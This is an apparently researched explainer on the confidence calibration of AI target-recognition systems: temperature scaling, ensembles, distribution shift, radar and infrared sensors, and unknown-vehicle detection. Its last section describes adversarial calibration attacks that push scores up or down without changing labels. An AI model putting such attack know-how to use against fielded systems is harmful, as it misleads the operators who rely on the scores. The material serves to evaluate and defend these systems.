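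Most vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, greatly overstated their confidence in 2025. Xuan and colleagues measured ECEs above 0.25 in most of their tests of models not specifically trained to reason with images. On a demanding set of picture questions from many academic subjects, GPT-4.1 answered 65.0% correctly with an ECE of 0.321. OpenAI's o3, which can work with the image while reasoning, answered 73.7% correctly with an ECE of 0.047. Accuracy explains little of this difference, since the older o1 answered 70.4% correctly with an ECE of 0.245. Training to reason with images may be the cause, but the models also differ in undisclosed ways. On one set of visual mathematics problems, o3's ECE rose to 0.242.

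Most models were also worse calibrated on images than on text. When Xuan and colleagues presented the same content in both forms, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text. A vendor's calibration figures for text questions are therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a system will be on drone footage.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied four of these models in simulation. They averaged the probabilities of the tokens that encode each movement and compared that average with how often the robot completed its task. Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, as the robot gathered more information, and then levelled off or got worse.

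The late decline occurs because the probabilities concern the next movement, while the operator cares about the whole task. A robot that has already knocked over the bottle it was meant to lift can still have a very high probability for its next arm movement. Confidence was also too high for some parts of the movement and too low for others, which a single average hides.

### Compressing a model for a small device

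Drones and handheld devices often need small or compressed models. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model quantised to 4 bits and SmolVLM2, a much smaller model at 16 bits. The confidence scores were geometric means of token probabilities.

On 2,000 questions about pictures, the compressed Qwen model had an average score of 0.999 but was right 55.6% of the time. Every score was above 0.9. An operator who reviewed only answers below 0.95 would have reviewed none and accepted all roughly 890 errors. SmolVLM2 was also overconfident on these questions, but less so, with an ECE of 0.228 against Qwen's 0.443.

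SmolVLM2 was underconfident when it wrote captions. Most of its scores were between 0.37 and 0.63, while Erol counted 92.2% of its captions as correct. Part of that gap comes from the measurement. A caption counted as correct if it shared one meaningful word with the reference, and long captions contain many words that could have been different, which lowers the geometric mean. Still, a score cutoff that suited one task would have failed on the other.

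These results don't show that compression caused the overconfidence, because the two models differ in size, precision and design, and Erol did not measure the calibration of the uncompressed Qwen model. Erol also cites research suggesting that 4-bit compression can improve or worsen calibration, depending on whether the original model was overconfident or underconfident. A developer who calibrates the full model and then compresses it for a drone needs to check the scores again.

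### Why a military model needs its own test

Knowing that a system uses a modern network is therefore not enough to predict whether it will be overconfident or underconfident. Older image classifiers tend to be overconfident and the newest ones underconfident, but only on photographs like those they were trained on. Most of the vision-language models tested in 2025 were overconfident, while the language models tested in 2026 included both overconfident and underconfident ones. SmolVLM2 was overconfident on one task and underconfident on another.

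A model that recognises vehicles in radar or infrared images probably resembles Hekler's medical models more than the ImageNet ones. Its developers are likely to have few labelled images, to start from a network trained on ordinary photographs, and to fine-tune it for a handful of similar-looking classes. This is an inference, because Hekler and colleagues did not test any military sensors. If it is correct, developers who choose ConvNeXt hoping for cautious scores may not get them.

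Adjusting confidence scores after wrongly guessing whether a model is overconfident or underconfident increases the error. Suppose a model's alerts have an average confidence of 77%, and 86% of them are correct. A developer who assumes overconfidence and subtracts nine points will show operators an average of 68%, and they may dismiss alerts that deserve attention. If only 68% are correct and the developer adds nine points, operators will see an average of 86% on alerts that are wrong almost a third of the time. ECE is 0.09 in both cases before the change, so it can't be used alone to choose the correction. Testers need the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, measured on images from the sensor in question, using the compressed model and score formula that operators will use.

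## How do temperature scaling and ensembles correct a score?

If a model's scores are too high or too low, developers can often correct them without retraining the model. Temperature scaling does this by dividing all the logits by one fitted number. An ensemble averages the scores of several models, which usually improves accuracy too but takes much more computation.

### Temperature scaling step by step

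The developer first sets aside a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training. Training cases are unsuitable because a large network gets nearly all of them right, so its high scores look justified. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, fitted the correction on training images, and calibration did not improve.

The developer then runs the model on the calibration set and looks for the temperature, T, that gives the lowest average log loss when the scores are

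score of class k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

A T above 1 lowers the top score, and a T below 1 raises it. Suppose the calibration set has 100 pictures, each with logits of 4, 2 and 0 in some order. The true class has a logit of 4 in 67 pictures, a logit of 2 in 24, and a logit of 0 in 9. The average log loss is 0.98 at T = 1, 0.83 at T = 2 and 0.85 at T = 3, and a finer search would find the lowest loss very close to T = 2.

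From then on, the system divides every logit by 2. For the earlier tank picture, the logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the scores are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The display changes from "tank, 87%" to "tank, 67%". The label stays the same because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order.

Finding T is easy if the model makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the loss then has a single lowest point. If the model makes no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, which pushes every score towards 100%. This can happen with a small set. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a one-in-13 chance of making no mistakes on 50 cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above as one safeguard,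 but this also rules out correcting an underconfident model.

The developer doesn't need the logits either, because raising each class's score to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same answer. A buyer could therefore correct a purchased system if it outputs the scores for all classes, not just the top one.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the T at which the average score equals the accuracy, instead of using log loss. They compared this with log loss on eight combinations of network and image dataset and got similar temperatures, all above 1. For the most overconfident network, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 19.9% to 5.3% with log loss and to 4.8% with their method.

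### What one number can and cannot fix

A single temperature works well when scores are too high, or too low, across the whole range. The 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 had this kind of error, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling works less well when a system is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. In the earlier example of 200 answers, those scored 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 were correct 85%, 70% and 60% of the time. If the system chooses between two classes, the three groups need temperatures of about 1.7, 1.3 and 0.5. The best single temperature is about 1.6, which changes the scores to 0.86, 0.66 and 0.53. ECE falls from 0.075 to 0.030, but the gap in the lowest group grows from five points to seven.

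Temperature scaling uses one number for all classes, so it can't lower the scores for "tank" while raising those for "truck". A linear correction that treats classes differently can, but it may also change the model's label. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never does. They therefore recommend it over more general linear methods for very accurate classifiers, whose labels are worth keeping.

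The ideal correction is often nonlinear. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that it includes the square of the logit even in a simple case, where a logistic regression classifies two classes that follow bell curves of different widths. Mattei and Loureiro call it an open question why temperature scaling works as well as it does.

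Temperature scaling also does little to help an operator decide which answers to check. With two classes, it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found no benefit from it when a model had to pick out uncertain pixels for review. With three or more classes, the order can change, but not necessarily for the better. For example, a picture with logits of 4, 2.2 and −10 scores 0.858 before scaling, just below the tank picture's 0.867, but at T = 2 it scores 0.710 and the tank picture scores 0.665.

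Language models also have a temperature setting, which uses the same formula as temperature scaling. Users normally adjust it by hand to make the text more or less varied, but developers can also fit it on labelled questions to correct scores. Mattei and Loureiro warn that temperature behaves less predictably on text because the model applies it to one token at a time. In their two-token example, raising the temperature sometimes made the whole output less random. A temperature that corrects the scores of single tokens may therefore not correct the score of a long answer.

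### More flexible corrections

**Platt scaling** suits yes-or-no alarms. It multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also correct an alarm whose scores are too high because tanks were more common in training than in use.

**Histogram binning** replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. For the 200 answers discussed above, it would give scores of exactly 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, which no single temperature can do. But each bin needs enough cases to measure its rate reliably. With 50 cases, as in the earlier test of alerts, a measured rate of 90% could mean a true rate as low as 79%. All the answers in a bin also get the same score, so the operator can no longer use the score to tell stronger answers from weaker ones.

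**Isotonic regression** finds the bin boundaries from the data and never gives a higher original score a lower corrected one. It works well when the errors don't follow a simple curve. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested corrections on five models that predict which telephone customers will leave, and isotonic regression was best for four of them. Temperature scaling failed on models built from decision trees, whose scores clustered at two extremes. However, isotonic regression can give a class a score of exactly zero. If that class is "civilian car", the display would show no chance of a civilian car, based on only a small sample.

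**Splines** fit a smooth curve from old scores to new ones, which avoids the jumps between bins. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested dozens of methods on 1,791 combinations of model and dataset, and its results favour smooth corrections of this kind over binning. Only 41 of the combinations involved images, so the result is less certain for recognition systems.

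**Vector and matrix scaling** extend the idea to many classes. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and shift, so it can correct errors that differ from class to class (*probly*, 2026). Matrix scaling also lets each class's new logit depend on the logits of all the others. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) compares this to adding another layer to the network and warns that it may overfit to chance features of the calibration set.

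Guo and colleagues' results for 110-layer ResNets show how much this matters. They used 5,000 calibration images in both cases below, but one dataset has 10 classes and the other has 100.

| Correction | Fitted numbers, 10 classes | ECE, 10 classes | Fitted numbers, 100 classes | ECE, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.6% | 0 | 16.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.8% | 1 | 1.3% |
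| Vector scaling | 20 | 0.9% | 200 | 1.3% |
| Matrix scaling | 110 | 1.0% | 10,100 | 25.5% |
| Histogram binning | varies | 0.6% | varies | 2.7% |
| Isotonic regression | varies | 0.8% | varies | 5.0% |

With 10 classes, every method improves calibration, and histogram binning does so slightly better than the others. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has to fit twice as many parameters as there are images, and it leaves the scores less well calibrated than before.

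The 2025 study of matrix scaling addresses this by adding penalties that keep the extra numbers small unless enough data supports them. On tabular data, this version lowered log loss by 0.021 on average, compared with 0.015 for temperature scaling. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the advantage was also about 0.006, but it mattered much less because both methods lowered the loss by about 0.6.

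A developer with only a few hundred labelled images should probably start with temperature scaling. Rahaman and Thiery fitted T for an ensemble on 50 images, and ECE fell from 13.9% to an average of 3.3%. The final ECE varied by about two points depending on which 50 images they used, so even a single parameter like T is uncertain when fitted on so little data. The developer also needs separate labelled images to check any correction, because a flexible one can look perfect on the images used to fit it.

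### Changing the training instead

Developers can also discourage extreme scores during training by using label smoothing, which changes the targets. With three classes and 5% smoothing, the target for the true class is 0.967 instead of 1, and the target for each of the others is 0.017 instead of 0. The loss is then lowest when the true class's logit is about 4 above each of the others.

Entropy regularisation adds a penalty that grows as the scores concentrate on one class. Focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the score of the true class and γ is a number the developer chooses. With γ = 3, the multiplier is 0.125 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.001 at 0.9, so raising a score that is already high barely reduces the loss.

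Training methods that reduce overconfidence can make a model underconfident. The image classifiers in *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) were slightly underconfident, probably because of label smoothing. Rahaman and Thiery saw the same with heavy use of mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels. A temperature below 1 can correct this, but a developer who changes the training method has to fit the temperature again.

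Training a model specifically to give calibrated scores seems to add little if a developer corrects the scores afterwards, so it is most useful when nobody can fit a correction later. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks and found that, after post-hoc calibration, no training method consistently beat ordinary log loss. Without post-hoc calibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation usually gave the best scores on data that differed from the training data.

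Temperature scaling may work less well for classes that look alike. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves that, for networks that fit their training data perfectly, temperature scaling gets worse as the classes overlap more, while a modified form of mixup remains effective. Tanks and trucks in blurred infrared images could well overlap in this way, though the study did not test military images.

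### How an ensemble changes the score

To build an ensemble, a developer usually trains the same network several times from different random starting points, then averages the scores for each class. The networks tend to give similar scores to pictures like those in the training set and more varied scores to unfamiliar ones. If three networks give "tank" scores of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94, the average is 0.94. If they give 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the average drops to 0.75.

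Lower scores are an improvement if the networks are overconfident. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. A single network was right 94.1% of the time with an ECE of 3.4%. An ensemble was right 95.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.7%, without further correction.

If the networks are already calibrated, however, averaging their scores makes the combined score underconfident. Suppose tanks and trucks are equally common, and two networks rely on independent clues. Each is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a score of 0.8, so both are calibrated. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when both answer "tank", they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). Their average score is 0.8. Real networks share many of their errors, so the gap is usually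 smaller.

Averaging calibrated members makes an ensemble underconfident whenever it is more accurate than its average member, because its top score can't exceed the average of its members' top scores. For example, if calibrated members are right 71% of the time, their top scores average 71%, so the ensemble's top scores average at most 71%. If averaging raises accuracy to 78%, the ensemble is underconfident by at least seven points. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) proves that if the members and the ensemble are all calibrated on their top labels, the ensemble is no more accurate than its average member.

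Rahaman and Thiery's results on CIFAR-100 fit this closely:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Ensemble of uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Ensemble of temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Ensemble, with one temperature fitted to the average | 78.4% | 3.4% |

They recommend averaging the models' predictions first and then fitting a single temperature, which was below 1 in all their experiments. Roschewitz and colleagues agree for familiar data but found that temperature scaling before averaging worked better when conditions changed.

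When an ensemble's members differ widely in confidence, an overconfident member can also dominate the average, as *Wisdom of Committees* warns. If one network gives "tank" 0.99 and two others each give it 0.40, the average is about 0.60 and the label is "tank", although both of those networks favoured something else.

### What an ensemble costs on a drone or vehicle

Temperature scaling adds almost no computation, but an ensemble of five networks needs five times the memory and processing of one. If a drone's processor can run one network on 30 video frames a second, it can run all five on only six. A vehicle or ground station with a larger computer may have enough memory and processing power for an ensemble, but a small drone often doesn't.

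A few networks provide most of an ensemble's benefit. In one of Rahaman and Thiery's tests, the Brier score improved from 0.464 with a single network to 0.440 with four and 0.432 with fifteen, so the first three added networks brought three quarters of the total gain.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. The system runs the network several times on the same picture, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time, and averages the results. This saves memory but not processing time. In Zamyatin and colleagues' test, the method cut ECE from 3.4% to 2.1%, a smaller improvement than the full ensemble's, and accuracy fell slightly.

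BatchEnsemble saves both because its members share one large set of weights, and each adds only a few small multipliers of its own. The evidence that it works is mixed. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) found that it matched full ensembles on tabular data and time series. On one dataset, it used 7,584 weights, compared with 46,100 for ten separate networks. But on CIFAR-10, Zamyatin and colleagues measured an ECE of 3.2% for BatchEnsemble, hardly better than a single network's, and found that its members gave nearly identical scores.

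Blørstad and colleagues suspect that image networks already share too many weights for the ensemble members to become different, though they admit this doesn't explain all the earlier results. The image test is more relevant to a drone's camera. Zamyatin and colleagues recommend measuring how much the members differ, and a buyer could ask for that figure, because averaging near-identical scores corrects almost nothing.

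## Do corrected scores hold when conditions change?

Corrected scores often don't hold when conditions change. A correction such as temperature scaling matches scores to how often the model was right on the calibration set, but it includes no check that new pictures resemble that set. In the earlier example, the top-scoring class was right for 67 of 100 pictures with logits of 4, 2 and 0, so a temperature of 2 gave a score of 67%. Suppose the network produces the same logits in haze but is right only 45 times in 100. The display would still show 67%. Lowering the score to 45% would take a temperature of about 6, but the developer would need labelled pictures taken in haze to find that value.

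Calibration can get much worse when the data changes, even on easy tasks. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that a digit classifier calibrated on postcodes and house numbers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.5% on familiar data and 16.2% on a third dataset, of handwritten digits.

A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. For a recognition system, it can take several forms:

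- The inputs change. The same vehicles appear in fog, from another angle or through another sensor.
- The base rates change. Each kind of object looks the same as before, but targets are rarer or more common.
- Objects appear that the model has no label for.

*Shift Happens* (2021) also lists concept shift, where the correct label for the same image changes, for example because friendly crews have started driving captured tanks. Several changes can happen at once, as in the Air Force test that Simpson described, and an adversary can cause some of them deliberately.

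### When targets become rarer

Scores can be corrected exactly only when the change is in base rates. Suppose a system chooses between "target" and "not a target", and its scores are calibrated on data in which half the objects are targets. Of 100 objects scored 0.90, 90 are targets and 10 are not. Because targets and non-targets are equally common, a target must be nine times as likely as a non-target to get this score. For example, 9% of targets and 1% of non-targets might get it.

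Now the system flies over an area where 5% of objects are targets. Among 2,000 objects, 100 are targets and 1,900 are not. Nine of the targets and 19 of the other objects get a score of 0.90. Only 9 of these 28 objects are targets, so the score should be 0.32.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any score and any number of classes:

new score of class k = s_k × (new rate of k / old rate of k) / (the sum of the same product over all classes)

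The product is 0.90 × 0.05/0.50 = 0.09 for "target" and 0.10 × 0.95/0.50 = 0.19 for "not a target". Dividing 0.09 by their sum, 0.28, gives a corrected score of 0.32 for "target", so the label changes to "not a target". *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier needs this correction, because its scores reflect the old base rates.

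Platt scaling can make this correction, and temperature scaling can't. In this example, a score of 0.50 should now be 0.05, but with two classes temperature scaling leaves it at 0.50 whatever the temperature.

The new rate is hard to know. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes several ways to estimate it from unlabelled data. One uses the system's known error rates. If tests showed that the system flags 90% of targets and 10% of everything else, and it now flags 14% of objects, the target rate must be 5%, because 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14. Another method starts from the old rates, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new rate and repeats until the rate settles. This method needs scores that are calibrated for every class, not just the highest-scoring one.

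All these methods assume that each class still looks the same. Suppose the new area has more farm machinery, and the system flags 15% of non-targets instead of 10%. It then flags 18.75% of all objects, and the first method gives a target rate of 11%, more than double the true 5%. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and small photographs, where researchers can change the base rates and keep everything else fixed, but in a new theatre of operations the base rates will rarely be the only thing that changes.

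### When the images change

No comparable formula exists for fog or a new camera, because nobody knows in advance how much accuracy will fall. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the median ECE over the distorted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

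| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, uncorrected | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these distorted images, but much less than it does on clean ones. On ImageNet it removed under a third of the median calibration error, while the ensemble removed more than two thirds. Unlike a fixed temperature, an ensemble lowers its scores when its members disagree. Size alone doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under moderate or strong distortion.

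The results were less favourable on data about clicks on online advertisements, where temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and the ensemble's was 0.100. Hekler and colleagues later found that a correction fitted on clean photographs can harm an underconfident model, which is another reason not to assume that some correction is always better than none.

Artificial blur may not behave like a real change of equipment or place, so Roschewitz and colleagues tested their 420 classifiers on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and photographs from new locations. The base rates also changed in four of the tasks.

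Ensembles were better calibrated than single models under these shifts, whichever correction they used. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which have already been trained on very large image collections, were also better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. A further test indicated that this advantage came from the earlier training and not from the models' size. Ensembles of these fine-tuned classifiers gave the best results overall.

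For single models, the most effective step was adding photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that this improved calibration under shift on every task, even for mammograms, which look nothing like the textures. With the textures added, simple temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. The textures probably help because no label is right for them, so including them lowers scores in general. They often made calibration worse in ensembles, which already give lower scores on unfamiliar images.

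Lowering scores can worsen calibration in normal conditions. On five of the eight tasks, methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on familiar data. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time in clear weather, with scores averaging 90%, and 70% of the time in haze, with scores averaging 85%. Raising the scaling temperature might lower the average scores to 83% in clear weather and 74% in haze. The gap in haze would shrink from 15 points to 4, but a gap of 7 points would open in clear weather. If nine missions in ten fly in clear weather, the average gap would grow from 1.5 points to 6.7. A developer might accept that if the dangerous mistakes happen in haze, but a single ECE figure would show only that calibration had worsened.

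### Satellite images under cloud

Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles solved the problem for satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output, which is how developers usually deploy such models. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths.

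| Encoders | ECE, clean images | ECE, cloud level 3 | ECE, cloud level 3, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The scores were already close to calibrated on clean images, so the calibration set probably gave little reason to change them. Under cloud, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and almost every model became overconfident. The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order).

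Ensembles helped only in some cases. With the Prithvi encoder, an ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at cloud level 3 but raised it by 0.027 at level 5. These ensembles were weaker than Ovadia's because their five members shared one frozen encoder and differed only in the final classifier, so any encoder error on a cloudy image affected all five. Using a Gaussian process as the final classifier roughly halved calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

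Surprisingly, Lehmann and colleagues found that encoders trained on satellite images became more overconfident than those trained on ordinary photographs. The satellite encoders' outputs changed less when cloud or blur covered the scene, so they may have given the classifier little indication that the scene was obscured. This evidence is correlational, and the two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and size. The study used artificial clouds and did not test fully fine-tuned models, which did well in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues.

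### Radar and infrared recognition

Military recognition often relies on synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Most research on recognising vehicles in these images uses MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten vehicle types, including T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers and a bulldozer. Under "standard operating conditions", the radar points 17° below the horizontal for the training images and 15° below it for the test images. The best classifiers are nearly perfect on this test, but Lee and Kim (2024) say in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* that this performance does not carry over to real use.

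"Extended operating conditions" are harder. They include angles of 30° or 45°, different versions of the same vehicle and partly hidden vehicles. In the US Air Force Research Laboratory study *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) trained classifiers on 25 images per class at 17°. With two classes to choose from, the same method was right 97.4% of the time at 15° and 90.7% at 30°. The tests used different sets of vehicles, so the comparison is rough.

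Even the standard results may overstate performance. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) warns that MSTAR's backgrounds are so strongly correlated that a classifier can score well with the vehicle missing from the image. The paper also counts more than 33 versions of the extended test in the literature, so results are hard to compare.

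Few of these studies measure calibration, but Lee and Kim (2025) do in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained on MSTAR images at 15° and tested on images at 17° and 30°. Temperature scaling was the best standard correction at every size of training set. Isotonic regression and a form of histogram binning helped little or made the scores worse. The binning method was also very sensitive to its settings. With a tenth of the training images, its ECE was 0.300 or 0.062, depending on one smoothing parameter. Because the test combined both angles, the overall ECE can't show how much calibration worsened at 30°.

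*Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021) corrected the confidence scores of a badly overconfident classifier for car radar. The corrections worked well in one test environment, but the scores were still too high in a second, harder one.

In infrared images, a detector's confidence can change with the background even when the target stays the same. Zhang and Su showed this by moving people in thermal images onto different backgrounds. At low resolution, warm pavement or a recently driven vehicle can look much like a person. A detector calibrated over cool fields may therefore need its calibration checked again over a town in summer.

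Temperature scaling can also fail without any deliberate change of conditions. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) applied temperature scaling to a detector of people in thermal images and measured an ECE of 0.459 both before and after. This may be because temperature scaling only moves a yes-or-no score towards or away from 0.5, so it can't lower scores across the whole range.

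### Vehicles the model has never seen

A classifier with ten labels has to give one of them to every vehicle, even one that fits none of them, and correcting its scores doesn't change that. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such vehicles before the operator sees a label. The system computes a number for how familiar the input looks, and if that number is below a threshold, the display shows "unknown" instead.

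The simplest measure of familiarity is the top confidence score. Lee and Kim tested it in a 2024 study by training a network on five of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and showing it all ten. A threshold on this score separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well. When they trained on the other five types instead, the scores for known and unknown vehicles overlapped much more and the threshold worked poorly. They chose each threshold using the test images, which a developer can't do for unexpected vehicles.

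Outlier exposure can improve the scores. The developer adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to divide its score evenly among the classes for each of them. Inkawhich used other radar images, mostly of ships, and tested the classifier on several kinds of unfamiliar input. AUROC here is the chance that a known vehicle gets a higher score than an unfamiliar input.

| Unfamiliar input | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, with outlier exposure |
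|---|---|---|
| Vehicle types left out of training | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated radar images on grass | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |

After ordinary training, the classifier usually gave random noise a higher confidence score than a real vehicle of a type it was trained on. Outlier exposure fixed that almost completely but hardly helped with new vehicle types, the case an operator is most likely to meet. Even with an AUROC of 0.84, a threshold that accepts 95% of known vehicles would catch only about 40% of unknown ones, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

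A stricter threshold would reject more unknown vehicles, but also more known vehicles seen in new conditions. For example, a network trained at 17° may reject a T-72 seen at 30°, even though the operator still wants it labelled correctly. Inkawhich describes this as a critical trade-off between detecting unknown classes and generalising to new conditions.

Ensembles can also be overconfident when conditions change. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to identify ten groups of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them with sequences from 60 other groups mixed in. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their answers with scores of 0.9 or higher were right.

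Lehmann and colleagues found that discarding the least confident 10% of answers barely improved accuracy under heavy cloud. They suggest looking for signs of change inside the network instead, for example by measuring how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images. This may work less well for the satellite encoders, whose representations changed least when the images got worse.

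Out-of-distribution detection also misses changes in base rates. When targets become rare, each image still resembles the training data, so the system doesn't show "unknown" even though only 32% of the alerts it scores at 90% are now correct. When the detector does flag an image, the operator knows not to trust the score but has no better one to use.

### Missing figures for military sensors

The published evidence on military sensors is mostly about accuracy. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 260 research contributions and proposes judging radar recognition by accuracy, generalisation, robustness and efficiency. Calibration is not one of its criteria. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on satellite-image models and found none that reported a calibration measure. Zhang and Su say that calibration measures are also missing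 for recent detectors on their benchmark of infrared drone images. Their own detector had a localisation-aware ECE of 0.065 to 0.069 before any correction, depending on how clearly people stood out from the background. However, its test images came from the same collection as its training images.

No published data appear to show how the scores of a fielded military system change with viewing angle, weather and the share of real targets. Simpson's spoken account of the Air Force test comes closest. Militaries may hold better data, but an outside reader can't tell whether a system calibrated at 17° is still right close to 90% of the time when it reports "tank, 90%" at 30°.

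## Can an adversary manipulate the score?

An adversary can manipulate the score, at least on digital images where they can change every pixel. The evidence from painted vehicles and battlefield decoys is more limited.

Unlike bad weather, an opponent can search for a system's weak points. Suppose testers try a system under 100 equally common combinations of viewing angle, background and paint. Alerts scored 90% are right 94% of the time in 95 of the combinations and 14% of the time in the other five. The overall rate is 90%, so the scores look calibrated. If an opponent finds one of the five and uses it for every vehicle, only 14% of the alerts scored 90% will be right.

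### Changing the score but not the label

Most research on adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input, tries to make a model give the wrong label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, instead changed the confidence score and kept the label the same. They studied four types of attack:

- Underconfidence attacks lower every score.
- Overconfidence attacks raise every score towards 100%.
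- Maximum miscalibration attacks lower the scores of right answers and raise those of wrong ones.
- Random confidence attacks push each score towards a number drawn at random, so the scores look plausible but mean little.

They tested ResNet and Vision Transformer models on two sets of photographs and one of German traffic signs. The table shows two of the six combinations. The ResNet was right 88.1% of the time and the Vision Transformer 94.7%, with or without an attack.

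| Attack | ResNet, CIFAR-100: average score | ResNet: ECE | Vision Transformer, traffic signs: average score | Vision Transformer: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | 92.2% | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 49.8% | 0.459 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 97.6% | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 50.9% | 0.519 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 | 53.8% | 0.454 |

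In theory, the maximum miscalibration attack can raise ECE to 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. With three classes and 90% accuracy, that is 0.70. Of every 100 answers, the 90 right ones would have scores just above 33%, and the ten wrong ones would have scores of 100%. An operator who acted only on high scores would therefore act only on the errors. The attacker has to know which answers are right, as an army would if the system were classifying its own vehicles.

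A developer who monitors only accuracy will miss all four attacks, because none of them changes the predicted label. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Emde, Pinto and colleagues raised an ImageNet classifier's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% this way, with changes to the images too small for a person to notice. Training the classifier on attacked images helped, but another attack still raised its calibration error from 9.0% to 13.5%.

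Monitoring ECE as well helps but is not sufficient. The overconfidence attack on the traffic-sign model lowered ECE from 0.040 to 0.029 because the original scores were slightly too low on average. This would look like an improvement to a developer. Emde and colleagues also point out that an attacker could damage calibration on purpose so that the owner withdraws the system for investigation.

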